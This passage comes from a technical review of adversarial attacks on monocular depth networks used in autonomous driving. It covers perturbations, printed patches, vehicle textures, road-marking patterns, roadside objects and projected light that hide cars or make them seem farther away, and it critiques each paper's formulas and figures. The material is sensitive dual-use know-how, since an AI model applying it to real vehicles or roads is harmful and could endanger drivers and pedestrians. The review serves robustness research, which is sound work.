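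However, when Wong and colleagues optimised one perturbation for Monodepth and Monodepth2 together, it fooled both as well as separate perturbations did, at every bound. Adding two separate perturbations together worked about as well only at the smallest bound. An attacker who knows that a vehicle uses one of several networks, and has copies of them all, may therefore not need to know which one it is. Wong and colleagues hoped that optimising for many networks might eventually produce perturbations that work on any network. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they tested the joint perturbation only on the two networks they had optimised it for.

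Later results on transfer are mixed, and they involve visible patterns, mostly in stereo systems. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that optimising a patch over several networks did not meaningfully improve transfer. Xing and colleagues report that their stereo patches transfer well, though some results on KITTI are weaker. For single cameras, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* found that scratch patterns optimised on one depth network still shifted the predictions of others. The poor transfer of faint perturbations in 2020 therefore does not reliably predict how well other kinds of attack transfer.

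### Searching without access to the network

Daimo, Ono and Suzuki (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, avoided the transfer problem by attacking the network using only the depth map it returned for each image they submitted. They did not need its parameters or a substitute network.

The method keeps a population of candidate perturbations. It combines and mutates them, submits the altered images to the depth model, and keeps the candidates that do best on two objectives, a small perturbation and a depth map close to that of the scene without the object. To limit the number of values to search, each candidate consists of a few small square patterns and a plan of which pattern goes on which part of the object. All changes stay on the object.

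They tried three cars from KITTI on Monodepth2. The top and middle of one car disappeared from the depth map, leaving a strip at about the height of the pavement. Another lost its bonnet and cabin but kept its front bumper, and the third hardly changed. In real indoor photographs, tested on a different network, a shelf and a door disappeared from the depth map but a sofa did not. In rendered scenes, wardrobes and refrigerators were easy to remove, but a dining set with thin legs was not, although the perturbation there covered only the top of the table.

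The lower parts of the cars may have survived because MonoDepth relied most on the bottom edge in van Dijk and de Croon's tests. The car's depth there is also already close to the road's, so changing it does little to reduce the total depth error that the optimiser minimises. Hiding all but the bumper may not matter much if the bumper alone is enough to trigger a vehicle's brakes. As with Wong and colleagues, the evidence is mainly pictures, and three cars are too few to estimate a success rate.

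The search is also slow. With 100 candidates and up to 5,000 generations, it could need up to 500,000 depth maps for one image, which would take about three hours at the speed Wong and colleagues measured for Monodepth2. Daimo and colleagues envisioned inspectors testing a system with the developer's permission. Fewer queries may achieve little. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024), a different black-box attack caused a mean error of only 0.92 m on Monodepth2 after 5,000 queries, while white-box attacks with a bound of 0.1 caused more than 10 m.

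### Was the danger small?

Wong and colleagues concluded that "we are safe for now", because their perturbations did not transfer and could not be computed in real time. They added that the attack could not cause harm outside academic research.

The argument about speed was the weaker of the two, because the 12 seconds per frame depends on the hardware and on the 500 steps. That time is 120 times too slow for a camera that takes ten pictures a second, and each perturbation fits only one picture. Zhang and colleagues used 20 steps, which would take less than half a second at the same speed per step, although they had a larger bound and only displaced objects. They also computed universal perturbations, which an attacker can prepare in advance and add to any image. These raised the average depth error from about 4 m to between 7 and 10 m, but could not hide a chosen object.

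Poor transfer protects a system only if its network is secret. Daimo and colleagues used the published, pretrained Monodepth2, and an attacker could do the same if a manufacturer built a product on a public network.

A better reason for the low risk is that anyone able to write exact pixel values into every frame could replace the whole picture, or the depth map itself. An attacker would also find it hard to reproduce a pattern of five brightness steps in a real street. So Wong and colleagues were probably right that their own attack posed little risk, but their result is little evidence of the risk from attacks that don't need to be faint.

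Later researchers took that route. Zhao and colleagues confined the changes to patches on the car. Kusakabe and colleagues, including Ono again, projected light onto real objects and made parts of them disappear, using an evolutionary search with the camera in the loop. Researchers still use faint changes across the whole image to test robustness. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025), for instance, changed 648 indoor images by at most 8 brightness steps to test a depth network built on DINOv2, a newer general-purpose image model.

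## Printed patches that change the depth of a whole object

A printed patch can have any colour a printer can produce but covers only a small area, whereas the faint perturbations of 2020 could change every pixel of a picture, but only by a few brightness steps. On the rear of the example car, a patch covering a ninth of the surface leaves about 12,400 pixels unchanged, and to hide the car the attacker must change the predicted depth at all of them. If the patch changed only the predicted depth of the area it covers, the depth map would still show the rest of the car.

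A depth network predicts the depth at each pixel from a wide area of the image around it, so a patch on a car's boot can in principle change the predicted depth of the wheels. But when van Dijk and de Croon removed the interior of a car from an image, MonoDepth's prediction hardly changed, because the network filled in the shape from the bottom and side edges. An ordinary sticker changes the image even less, so a patch needs a pattern that outweighs the cues from the rest of the object. In *SAAM*, Guesmi and colleagues pasted a patch of random noise into indoor scenes, and the predicted depth under it changed by only 0.01 on their scale, against 0.58 for an optimised patch.

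### One pattern for many pictures

A faint perturbation fits a single frame. A printed patch stays the same while the camera approaches, the light changes and other traffic passes behind the car, so the attacker needs one pattern that works in all these conditions. The attacks in this section all look for it in simulation. A program takes a picture of a street or room, alters the current patch at random (its size, angle, brightness and so on), pastes it in and runs the depth network. It then adjusts the patch's pixels by the same kind of gradient steps as in the digital attacks, while the network itself stays fixed. Over many pictures, changes that help in only one of them tend to cancel out, and changes that help in most of them add up. In symbols, the attacker looks for the patch P that minimises

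average over scenes and conditions of loss(F(scene with T(P) pasted in), t)

where F is the depth network, T is a random alteration and t is the target depth. The loss is the formula that turns the errors of all the pixels into one number, and the papers differ mainly in which pixels it includes and how heavily it weights them. Several add a penalty for colours that printers can't reproduce, and most penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture.

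Cheng and colleagues trained one patch with the random alterations and one without, and the patch trained with them caused an error about 40 per cent larger at distances from 7 to 35 m. They also tied the height at which they pasted the car to its size, so that a smaller car sat closer to the horizon. The networks rely heavily on vertical position, and a car pasted at random heights would often have been in an impossible place. A patch trained that way might have worked only on cars in such places.

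### A false depth under the patch

Yamanaka and colleagues included only the pixels under the patch in their depth loss:

L = Σ |d′ − t| over the patch mask

This formula does not reward changes elsewhere on the object. They attacked two networks, one trained to reproduce a stereo network's disparity maps and the other trained on measured distances.

The stereo-taught network predicted depths close to the target wherever the patch was, both in edited images and with printed patches, even when Yamanaka and colleagues turned the print 15 degrees to either side. The patches affected the other network less. A printed patch meant to look 150 m away had almost no effect near the bottom of the picture but worked better near the top, which the researchers attribute to the network's reliance on vertical position. This reliance hinders concealment less than it hinders their own aim, because the road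 behind the lower part of a car is close, so an attacker needs only a small change in predicted depth there.

They also trained patches on both networks at once. These patches changed both networks' predictions, but had a weaker effect on the second. A patch trained only on the second network had little effect on the first, even though it looked much like one of the jointly trained patches. They present all these results as depth maps and difference images, without error figures.

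To find out why the effect stayed local, they calculated how strongly each pixel of the depth map responds to the area under the patch:

H(u, v) = |Σ ∂D(u, v) ÷ ∂I(i, j, c)|

Here D(u, v) is the predicted depth at one pixel, and the sum runs over every pixel (i, j) and colour c in the patch area. H was high where real patches had changed the depth, so Yamanaka and colleagues treat H as a map of the region that a patch can affect.

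That reading probably goes too far. H sums the responses before taking the absolute value, so it measures the effect of brightening the whole patch area evenly. A pattern that brightens some pixels and darkens others could have an effect farther away. They had also trained their patches to change only the depth underneath, so a local effect is to be expected. Their other visualisation is more informative. It shows that the prediction in that area depended on a wide part of the surroundings without a patch, but almost entirely on the patch itself once one was added. The pattern therefore seems to work by displacing the influence of the surroundings.

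### The whole object in the loss

Cheng and colleagues extended the loss to every pixel of the object:

L = mean of (1 ÷ d′)² over the object mask

The loss is smallest when the predicted depth is as large as possible, so this attack aims for displacement. They also let the optimisation choose where on the car the patch should go. Testing the two changes separately on Monodepth2, with a patch on a ninth of the car's rear and the car 7 m away, gave these results:

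| Pixels in the loss | Patch position | Mean depth error | Share of the car moved by 10 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch only | fixed | 8.47 m | 23% |
| Patch only | optimised | 6.38 m | 16% |
| Whole car | fixed | 14.95 m | 52% |
| Whole car | optimised | 16.84 m | 65% |

Most of the gain came from the loss function. When the loss covered only the patch, the attack still changed the predicted depth of 23 per cent of the car, twice the area of the patch, so some of the effect spreads even when the patch is not optimised for it. Optimising the position made this version worse, since its loss does not measure how position affects the rest of the car.

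The patch's position still matters a lot. When Cheng and colleagues divided the car's rear into nine equal regions and trained a patch for each, the depth error ranged from 3.2 to 15.0 m. The best patch on a vehicle caused an error of 15.2 m on a second network, Depthhints, and 6.3 m on a third, Manydepth. Predicted depth shifted by 10 to 14 m for pedestrians, but the patch covered about a third of the body. For traffic barriers, it shifted by only 4 to 8 m.

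Mean error reveals little about concealment, as these figures show. Suppose the example car stands 7 m from the camera on the flat road, with the depth map capped at 80 m. If the car blended in perfectly, its mean depth would rise by about 17 m, almost the same as the 16.84 m in the last row of the table. But only 41 per cent of its pixels would move by 10 m or more, because the road behind the lower part of the car is less than 17 m from the camera. The patch moved 65 per cent of them that far. On a road like this, much of the car's lower half would have appeared farther away than the road beside it, while other parts would have moved too little.

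### Near and far objects in *APARATE*

Cheng and colleagues trained each patch for one photographed object. In *APARATE*, Guesmi and colleagues wanted a patch that would work on any car, or any person, at any distance. They ran an object detector over the training pictures and placed the patch at the centre of each box it drew, scaled to fit. Their loss treats the pixels under the patch differently from the rest of the box:

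L = (d′ − t)² under the patch + |d′ − t| on the rest of the object

The published algorithm uses the target t without setting it, so it is unclear whether the patches were meant to match the background or the farthest value. The results come from 100 KITTI scenes and are given as disparity, normalised from 0 at the farthest point to 1 at the nearest. Objects above 0.5 count as near.

| Network | Near: mean change | Near: pixels affected | Far: mean change | Far: pixels affected |
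|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 0.55 | 99% | 0.23 | 87% |
| Depthhints | 0.53 | 98% | 0.20 | 85% |
| Manydepth | 0.53 | 98% | 0.21 | 87% |

An object that starts at 0.3 can't lose more than 0.3, so the smaller change for far objects doesn't by itself mean that the attack is weaker there. The shares of affected pixels aren't comparable between near and far objects either, because a far pixel counts as affected after a change of 0.01 and a near one only after 0.1. On Monodepth2, going from the smallest of three patches to the largest raised the change from 0.46 to 0.66 for near objects and from 0.14 to 0.34 for far ones.

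Guesmi and colleagues report that nearly all the cars with a patch were completely concealed, and their pictures do show cars missing from the depth map. But the average fall in disparity, 0.55, is larger than blending into the background should produce. If the example car blends into a flat road, its disparity stays the same at the tyres and falls by the full amount at the roof, so it falls by half on average. A near car starts between 0.5 and 1, so blending would lower its disparity by 0.25 to 0.5. The measured average also covers the detector's whole box, whose corners contain background that shouldn't change, and this should make the average smaller. Tall vehicles with sky behind them could raise the figure, as could separate rescaling of the two depth maps, but it is more likely that many cars ended up farther away in the depth map than the road beside them.

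*APARATE* converts these changes to metres by treating them as percentages of distance, which fails even more clearly for far objects than for the car at 20 m. With the 0.23 for far objects, the conversion moves a car from 90 m to about 110 m. On the scale used earlier, where normalised disparity equals 5 m divided by distance, a car at 90 m has a disparity of 0.056 and can't lose 0.23. Only an object nearer than about 22 m could lose that much. For very near cars, the conversion understates the change. A car at 6.8 m has a disparity of 0.74, and a fall of 0.55 would put it at about 26 m, nearly 20 m farther away, while the percentage reading gives a shift of less than 4 m.

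A later paper by the same group, *SSAP* (2024), does not correct this. It repeats *APARATE*'s near-object figures for the three networks but drops the division into near and far, so the figures now appear to apply to all objects. It then applies 0.59, the kind of figure reported for near objects, to a car 90 m away, which puts the car at 143.1 m. On the scale above, an object would have to be within 8.5 m to lose that much disparity.

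*SSAP* also reports a mean squared change of 0.49, which it defines over all the pixels. For a whole picture, that would require a typical change of 0.7 everywhere, including the road and the sky, so the average presumably covers only the object.

*SSAP* adds a test on a transformer, MIMdepth. The patch changed MIMdepth's predictions by 0.59, more than it changed those of the three convolutional networks, which build up their predictions from small neighbourhoods of pixels. In *SAAM*, however, the group had found MIMdepth harder to fool than Monodepth2. An untargeted patch covering 5 per cent of the image changed MIMdepth's predictions by 0.47 and Monodepth2's by 0.59. The two experiments used different scenes, masks and targets, so they don't settle whether transformers are more or less vulnerable than convolutional networks.

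### A poster that hides furniture

*SAAM* applies the attack indoors and makes the patch less conspicuous. The optimisation starts from an ordinary picture, such as a painting, and may change each pixel only within a fixed bound, so the patch still passes for wall decoration. Guesmi and colleagues report a depth error of 60 per cent and an affected area of 99 per cent for patches covering 0.7 to 5 per cent of the image.

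Both numbers are averages over the patch mask, so they don't measure the effect on the rest of an object that the poster hangs on. The 60 per cent comes from a patch whose target was the farthest point in the scene. They tested concealment in a separate experiment, with the target set to the depth of the surroundings. They promise measurements as well as pictures for this experiment, but show only one figure of depth maps in which objects merge with the background. They report no target error and don't count how many objects vanished.

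The preprint's formula for targeted attacks has a more basic problem. It reads

L = d ⊙ (M × c)

where d is the clean depth, M the patch mask and c the target depth. The attacked depth d′ doesn't appear. Since the clean depth and the mask stay the same whatever the patch looks like, changing the patch can't change the loss, and the optimisation would have no direction to move in. The experiments must have used another formula, most likely |d′ − c| over the mask, but a reader can't tell from the text. The formula for untargeted attacks does contain the attacked depth.

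Some of the settings conflict as well. The target c is 20 m in one place and 1 in another, where 1 stands for the farthest point. The bound on the change to each pixel is 0.3 in the text and 0.03 in the table of settings, or about 77 and 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A change of 77 steps can visibly alter a painting, while one of 8 would be hard to notice. The larger value seems more plausible, because the training adds random noise of up to 0.1, which would overwhelm a pattern limited to 0.03. The structural similarity between the patch and the original picture is high, at 0.91 to 0.93, but it does not show which bound was used.

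*SAAM* therefore gives good evidence that a picture on a wall can be made to have a false predicted depth, even when it is partly covered or viewed at an angle, but its only evidence for hiding a larger object is one figure.

### Squares, straight lines and exponentials

Zhao and colleagues returned to cars in 2024 with patches whose shape could vary. Like *APARATE*, their loss splits the car into the part under the patch and the rest, but it uses an exponential for the rest:

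L = (d′ − t)² under the patch + exp(|d′ − t|) on the rest of the object

Both papers observe that the predicted depth changes quickly under a patch during training and slowly elsewhere. An optimiser that makes the easiest improvements will therefore reduce the error under the patch first. The remedy is to make errors outside the patch count for more, which depends on the slope of each loss term, meaning how much the loss falls when the error at a pixel shrinks slightly. For an error e, the slope is 2e for the squared term, 1 for the linear term and exp(e) for the exponential term.

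| Error at the pixel | Square (under the patch in both) | Straight line (rest of the object, *APARATE*) | Exponential (rest of the object, Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.23 |

At an error of 0.3, both losses give priority to the rest of the object, as intended. Above 0.5, the loss in *APARATE* instead gives priority to the pixels under the patch. Guesmi and colleagues justify the square by its slower growth, but it grows more slowly only for errors below 0.5. A near car whose target is the farthest point starts with an error above 0.5 everywhere, so training begins with the wrong priority. This may do little harm, because the error under the patch soon falls below 0.5 and the loss then gives priority to the rest of the car.

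With the exponential, the order never reverses. Zhao and colleagues claim that its slope is always greater than that of the square, which is true for equal errors, since exp(e) is at least 1.36 times 2e for any positive error e. However, the loss depends on the unit. In normalised disparity, where errors stay below 1, the exponential curves only gently. With errors in metres, a single pixel 20 m from its target would contribute almost 500 million and outweigh all the others.

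Even the right slopes don't guarantee the intended result. The slope measures how much the loss would improve with a better prediction at a pixel, but the attacker can change that prediction only by changing the patch, whose effect depends on the network. If a change in the patch moves the predicted depth beneath it ten times as far as the predicted depth of a wheel, a slope twice as steep at the wheel does not make up for the difference. The number of pixels also matters. If the patch covers a ninth of the car, the rest of the car has eight times as many pixels, so a loss that weights all pixels equally already puts most of its weight on that part.

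The papers' experiments conflict on which term has more effect. In *SSAP*, the two terms together changed the disparity by 0.55, while the patch term alone changed it by 0.24 and the term for the rest of the object alone by 0.18. Zhao and colleagues found that the patch term alone caused an error of 7.3 m and the exponential term alone 17.7 m, close to the 19.2 m for both. The straight line and the exponential are too similar at these errors to explain the difference, and the papers also used different patches, masks and car images.

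Neither paper reports the most useful control, which is the same patch trained with the same simple loss on every pixel of the object. The improvement could therefore come mostly from including the whole object in the loss, which Cheng and colleagues had already done, and only a little from the uneven slopes.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the patch's shape contributes. A fixed rectangle produced an error of 16.5 m, compared with 19.2 m when the optimisation could move and reshape the patch. When they instead optimised a pattern for the whole car and then searched for the best piece to cut out of it, the error was only 2.9 m. The pattern seems to work as a whole and to need optimising for its final shape. The benefit of a larger patch levelled off, and they consider about 18 per cent of the car's area the best compromise.

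### "Further" and "Disappear"

The work on shape-varying patches is the only one of these papers to measure how close a patch came to the depth of the empty scene. "Further" mode aims for the farthest value and "Disappear" mode for the depth map of the empty street. For patches with four sides of any slope, the results on Monodepth2 were:

| Mode | Target error, MSE_t | Deviation from clean, MSE_b | Mean loss of disparity | Mean depth error |
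|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Further" | 30.25 | 167.39 | 69% | 19.18 m |
| "Disappear" | 11.72 | 98.85 | 53% | 11.66 m |

The two modes start at different distances from their targets, so the much lower error for "Disappear" in the first column doesn't mean it came much closer to its goal. The untouched example car has a disparity of 36 pixels. Its squared error is 1,296 if the target is zero everywhere, and 432 on average if the target is the road. "Disappear" therefore starts with a third as much squared error to remove. Multiplying its 11.72 by three to put the modes on equal terms gives about 35, slightly worse than the 30.25 for "Further". The factor of three holds for a flat, open road. Finding the right factor for the paper's scenes would require the target error of the untouched car, which the paper doesn't report.

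The second column has the same problem. On this measure, a perfect "Disappear" patch would change the example car's disparity by 432 and a perfect "Further" patch would change it by 1,296, so a patch that succeeds at concealment should have a lower deviation.

The unit of these squared errors is also unclear. It can't be square metres, because the square root of 167.39 is 12.9, and a root mean square can't be smaller than the mean error over the same pixels, which is 19.18 m. Scaled disparity is more likely, but then nobody can convert 11.72 into a distance from the background in metres.

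The loss of disparity is easier to interpret. Perfect blending into a flat road would reduce the car's disparity by 50 per cent on average, and "Disappear" reduced it by 53 per cent. This loss is consistent with blending, but also with the whole car moving to about twice its distance. The depth error helps a little to distinguish these cases. Zhao and colleagues show a car whose clean depth is 6.77 m. If every pixel lost 53 per cent of its disparity, the car's depth would rise by 7.6 m, and if the car matched a flat road up to 80 m, by 16.7 m. The reported depth error of 11.66 m lies between the two. The prediction may therefore have partly followed the slope of the road, although differences between scenes could also raise the average error. The target errors and the pictures suggest substantial blending, but there is no measure of the outline.

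Shape mattered more in this mode than in "Further" mode, where all three shapes were within 1 per cent of each other. Here, four-sided patches had a target error of 11.72, circles 12.93 and rectangles 14.43. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an irregular shape suits the more complex target. That is plausible, but they don't report how much the result varies between training runs, so the difference could partly be due to chance.

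### Comparisons between the patches

Guesmi and colleagues, in *APARATE*, and Zhao and colleagues, in their work on shape-varying patches, both tested earlier patches on Monodepth2. In this table, the first pair of results is from Guesmi's tests on near objects, and the second pair is from Zhao's tests on a car.

| Patch | *APARATE*: change in disparity | *APARATE*: pixels affected | Zhao and colleagues: depth error | Zhao and colleagues: pixels affected |
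|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamanaka and colleagues | 0.13 | 26% | 1.45 m | 44% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.21 | 47% | 7.19 m | 83% |
| *APARATE* | 0.55 | 99% | 16.68 m | 96% |
| Shape-varying, rectangle | not tested | not tested | 19.18 m | 98% |

The two groups agree on the ranking, and the 16.68 m for *APARATE* is a better guide to its effect than that paper's own conversion. But the table does not compare the methods on equal terms. Zhao and colleagues used the published patch that Yamanaka and colleagues had trained on other networks, so its 1.45 m measures how well the patch transfers. For the method of Cheng and colleagues, they ran the original program, which also has to make the patch look like rust or dirt. The result was less than half of the 16.84 m that Cheng and colleagues had measured on the same network with the same share of the car covered. This gap is larger than most of the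 differences between methods.

The number of scenes the averages cover is also uncertain, because the errors for three of the patches match, to within a centimetre, those in the caption of a figure that shows a single car. The abstract gives 18 m instead of 19.18 m, as does the abstract of the journal version by Zhao and colleagues.

In the preprint on shape-varying patches, the printed formula for the share of affected pixels subtracts the target depth, but the text implies that it should subtract the clean prediction, as the formula in *APARATE* does. The preprint's results show that the text is right. The patch of Yamanaka and colleagues hardly changed the car's predicted depth, so nearly all the car's pixels were still far from the target depth, and the printed formula would have given a value close to 100 per cent instead of the reported 44.

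The comparison used only "Further" mode, so it ranks patches by how far away they make a car appear. Zhao and colleagues did not train the earlier methods to match the predicted depth of the empty scene, so their results can't show which method is best at hiding a car.

### The printed patch at 7 metres

Zhao and colleagues also printed their patches and photographed a car 7 m from the camera, alone and among other cars. The depth error exceeded 7 m in both settings, so the car appeared more than twice as far away as it was. The error in simulation was much larger, at about 19 m. Printing and real light probably explain some of the difference. The researchers note that strong light washes out the pattern and that rain, snow or poor visibility weakens it.

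The test is not sufficient evidence of concealment. The paper gives no target error for the photographs. If the example car stood at 7 m and its whole rear appeared at 14 m, its depth would match the flat road only along one row, halfway up the car. To blend into that road, the car would need a mean depth error of about 17 m, ranging from almost zero at the tyres to more than 60 m just under the roof.

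Cheng and colleagues had driven towards a car with a printed patch on it and measured a mean error of 7.8 m over 1,278 video frames. Their physical test was much larger and included changing light and viewpoints, but they designed the patch to produce the farthest depth value. Neither experiment measured whether the printed patch gave a car the depth of the road behind it.

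## Surface textures, road markings, projected light and lens damage

A flat printed patch works best when the camera faces it directly. As the camera moves to one side, the patch looks narrower and the rest of the car takes up more of the picture. Suppose the example car is a box 4.5 m long, with a patch covering a ninth of its rear.

| Camera's angle from straight behind | Apparent width of the patch | Patch's share of the visible car |
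|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 11% |
| 30° | 87% | 4.5% |
| 60° | 50% | 2.1% |
| 80° | 17% | 0.7% |

Distance removes detail as well. At 10 m, one pixel of the example camera covers 1.4 cm of the print, and at 40 m it covers 5.6 cm, so any finer pattern averages out. Attackers can allow for some of this in training. Yamanaka and colleagues, for example, modelled perspective so that their optimisation included slanted views of the patch. But training can't bring back an area that the camera no longer sees. Other researchers have therefore changed the object's whole surface, the road in front of it, the roadside, the light falling on the object, or the camera.

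### A texture over the whole vehicle

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, covered entire vehicles with an optimised texture. Their attack, 3D2Fool, repeats a small square pattern across the bodywork, so a camera on any side captures many copies of it. The training program randomly crops and rotates the pattern so that it doesn't depend on the shape of one car. It also adds simulated rain, fog, glare and shadow.

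The paper calls its loss a "vehicle vanishing loss", but it is the same loss Cheng and colleagues used, so this attack also aims for displacement.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested the texture on four types of vehicle in a driving simulator, with the camera 3 to 15 m away at any angle. The last column shows the share of the vehicle's pixels whose depth changed by at least 10, presumably in metres.

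| Network | Mean change in depth | Pixels changed by 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 12.75 m | 50% |
| Depthhints | 10.31 m | 41% |
| Manydepth | 6.78 m | 25% |
| Robustdepth | 2.24 m | 3% |

The attack nearly failed on Robustdepth, a network trained on simulated bad weather. On Monodepth2, a random texture caused a change of 3.07 m, and *APARATE*, the best of the earlier patches, caused one of 6.88 m. But the researchers had spread each earlier patch over the whole vehicle, which its designers never intended, so the comparison doesn't measure how quickly an ordinary flat patch fails as the angle changes.

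Zheng, Lin and colleagues describe the vehicle as vanishing completely, and some of their depth maps do show this, but the averages are less clear. If the attack had reached its target, nearly every pixel should have moved by more than 10 m, and on Monodepth2 only half did. If the cars had instead blended into the flat road of the example, with distances spread evenly from 3 to 15 m and a cap of 80 m, about 46 per cent of the pixels would have moved that far, but the mean change would have been about 19 m, and the measured mean is a third lower than that.

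The effect still depends on the viewpoint. The error on Monodepth2 exceeded 20 m in two ranges of angles, 60–120° and 230–300°, which are probably views of the car's long sides. If the test views covered all directions evenly, the average error at the remaining angles must have been below 9 m. Zheng, Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker effect at those angles to steeply sloping panels and the small textured area in view. The effect was strongest at distances within about 9 m and declined beyond that. Sun and rain reduced it by less than 4 per cent, and fog increased it, although fog also disturbs Monodepth2 without an attack. The predicted distance shifted by an average of 15 m for buses, more than for cars, and by only 8 m for pedestrians.

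For a physical test, the researchers put the printed texture on 1:24 model cars and took 300 photographs with a phone. Monodepth2's predictions changed by 10.2 m outdoors and 10.7 m indoors, and about 40 per cent of the pixels passed the threshold. A 1:24 model half a metre away looks like a full-sized car at 12 m, so these distances apply to the equivalent full-sized scene. The test included real printing and light, but not a real car's reflective paint or a camera moving along a road.

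### A pattern on the road

A texture or patch works only on the object that carries it. In *Beware of Road Markings*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead put the pattern on the road, between the camera and any obstacle that might appear. Their attack, AdvRM, disguises the pattern as a road marking.

The idea came from a measurement of which pixels influence an obstacle's predicted depth. For each pixel, they calculated

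S = (1 ÷ 3) × Σ |∂(mean depth of the obstacle) ÷ ∂I(c)|

where the sum runs over the three colour values c. Opposite effects can't cancel here, as they could in Yamanaka and colleagues' map H. S was high on the road close to the obstacle in all eight networks they examined, three convolutional and five transformer-based. This fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that the place where an object meets the ground largely determines its predicted depth.

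A direct test by Liu and colleagues supports the map. They put patches of similar size on the road, above the obstacle and to its right, and measured how much Monodepth2's predicted distance grew. For a car 12 m away, the increases correspond to a predicted distance of about 34 m with the patch on the road, 17 m with the patch above the car, and 15.5 m with the patch beside it. The patch beside the car, which resembles the billboard Wong and colleagues wondered about, had some effect, but far too little to hide a car.

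The main experiment pasted cars, pedestrians and roadblocks into 100 KITTI street scenes at about 12 m, with a patch as wide as the lane and about 4.5 m long. Averaged over the eight networks, the predicted distance rose by 151 per cent, which by the paper's conversion makes an obstacle at 12 m appear to be at 30 m. Results varied widely between networks, and the same conversion gives 16 m for MiDaS and 66 m for DPT, both transformers, with a median of about 24 m. The conversion assumes that a network's output is proportional to distance. MiDaS-type networks predict disparity with an unknown scale and offset, so a percentage change in their output does not correspond to a fixed change in metres.

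AdvRM pushes the whole obstacle farther away and doesn't try to blend it into the background. Its loss has no target depth, and it gives extra weight to pixels that have moved less than the others, so that the shift is even. An even shift doesn't suit an obstacle on a road. If the example car blended into the flat road, only 88 per cent of its pixels would move more than 14 per cent farther away. In the experiment, at least 94 per cent of the obstacle's pixels moved that far on six of the eight networks. The obstacles had therefore probably lost contact with the road in the depth map, while keeping their outlines. A separate term in the loss helps conceal the attack by keeping the predicted depth of the road under the patch close to its original value.

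AdvRM outperforms a patch on the object when there are several obstacles. With three pedestrians in the lane, AdvRM raised their predicted distance by 242 per cent, while Cheng and colleagues' patch, made for one known obstacle, raised it by 14 per cent. However, an AdvRM patch optimised with pedestrians had almost no effect on roadblocks when the network was GLPN, another transformer, so the claim that AdvRM works on any obstacle is too broad.

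The attack also needs full access to the network. Patches optimised on one network changed the predictions of others by less than 7 per cent, even with three techniques meant to improve transfer. Shortening the patch weakened the attack, and leaving a gap between the patch and the obstacle weakened it on two of the three networks tested. Simulated leaves and plastic bags on the patch did not stop the attack. The physical test used Monodepth2 with a printed road and a model car at a scale of 1:50. The car's predicted distance roughly doubled over a stretch equivalent to 3 m of driving, but the test did not include driving over a full-sized pattern.

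### Ordinary objects at the roadside

In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used common objects such as poles, flags, ladders, bins and clumps of grass instead of printed patterns. They placed each object where the network would associate it with something else in the scene. For instance, a ladder near the camera made a distant tree appear almost as close as the ladder. The researchers call this perspective hijacking and think it works when the two things share a texture or line up with each other, or when the added object covers an edge that the network needs.

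The attacker needs the camera's parameters and the depth maps that the network returns, but doesn't need to know the network's inner workings. A search program inserts a 3D model of the object into a photograph, tries different positions and angles, and keeps those that change the target's predicted depth most. This takes less access than AdvRM, but the attacker still has to submit edited pictures to the network or a similar one. Arrangements found for Monodepth2 also worked on Depthhints and Manydepth, with errors only 2 and 3 m smaller on average.

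The search maximises |d′ − d|, so the attacker does not choose whether the target appears nearer or farther. The mean error was 14.75 m in edited KITTI images and 10.14 m in 200 real scenes at test sites and on closed roads. In the edited images, the median error was about 11 m for vehicles and nearly 20 m for trees. These figures combine errors in both directions. A tree that appears much too close is a false obstacle and should not count as a successful concealment.

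One real scene shows something close to concealment. A traffic sign covered the foot of a tree, and the tree's predicted depth merged with that of another tree farther back. Zheng, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of perspective information at the root. This is a single example, and the depth map still contained an obstacle, but farther away.

The added object's size mattered less than its shape. Flags and barrier poles caused median errors above 20 m, while roadblocks and hydrant posts caused errors below 6 m. The median error was around 20 m with the object 5 to 20 m from the camera, but could fall to 3 m at 40 m. It stayed above 10 m when the object's direction from the camera was up to 3° off the best position. The search averaged over five consecutive frames so that an arrangement would work for a moving car. Without averaging, the error dropped below 4 m two frames away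 from the intended one. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (2025) takes a related approach, generating the adversarial object with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

### Light projected onto an object

In December 2025, Kusakabe and colleagues reported an attack that projects a coloured pattern onto an object. A camera photographs the scene, and the network estimates a depth map from the picture. An evolutionary search compares this map with the map of the scene without the object, then proposes new patterns. Because the search uses the real projector and camera, it doesn't need to simulate reflections, stray light or camera noise.

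A pattern optimised in simulation removed the right half of a model locker from the simulated depth map, but had much less effect when the researchers projected it onto the real model. The search with real equipment produced a real-world effect comparable to the simulated one.

All the physical tests used a model room at 1/12 scale. With an older indoor depth network by Laina and colleagues, the left half of a gas stove disappeared, and so did nearly all of a sofa except an armrest that the projector did not light. The small version of Depth Anything v2, a recent network, placed most of a locker at the same depth as the wall behind it, but not the locker's edges.

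The presence rate for that locker was 0.312, so on average 31 per cent of the original gap to the background remained. If the edges had kept the full gap and the rest had matched the wall exactly, the edges would have made up 31 per cent of the measured area. The average doesn't show how the error was distributed, but the picture suggests a rim like the one in prediction C earlier.

A projector can brighten a surface but not darken it, so the object's own colour always shows through. The patterns are also plainly visible. In sunlight a projector would add little to the existing light, and the experiments took place indoors. The search tested about 25,000 patterns on the older network and 54,000 on Depth Anything v2. At one pattern a second, that would take about 7 and 15 hours, and the object, projector and camera would have to stay still throughout. The search loop makes the result realistic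 but also ties it to one scene. The experiments used only one camera position, so they do not show whether a pattern still works from another viewpoint.

### A scratch on the camera

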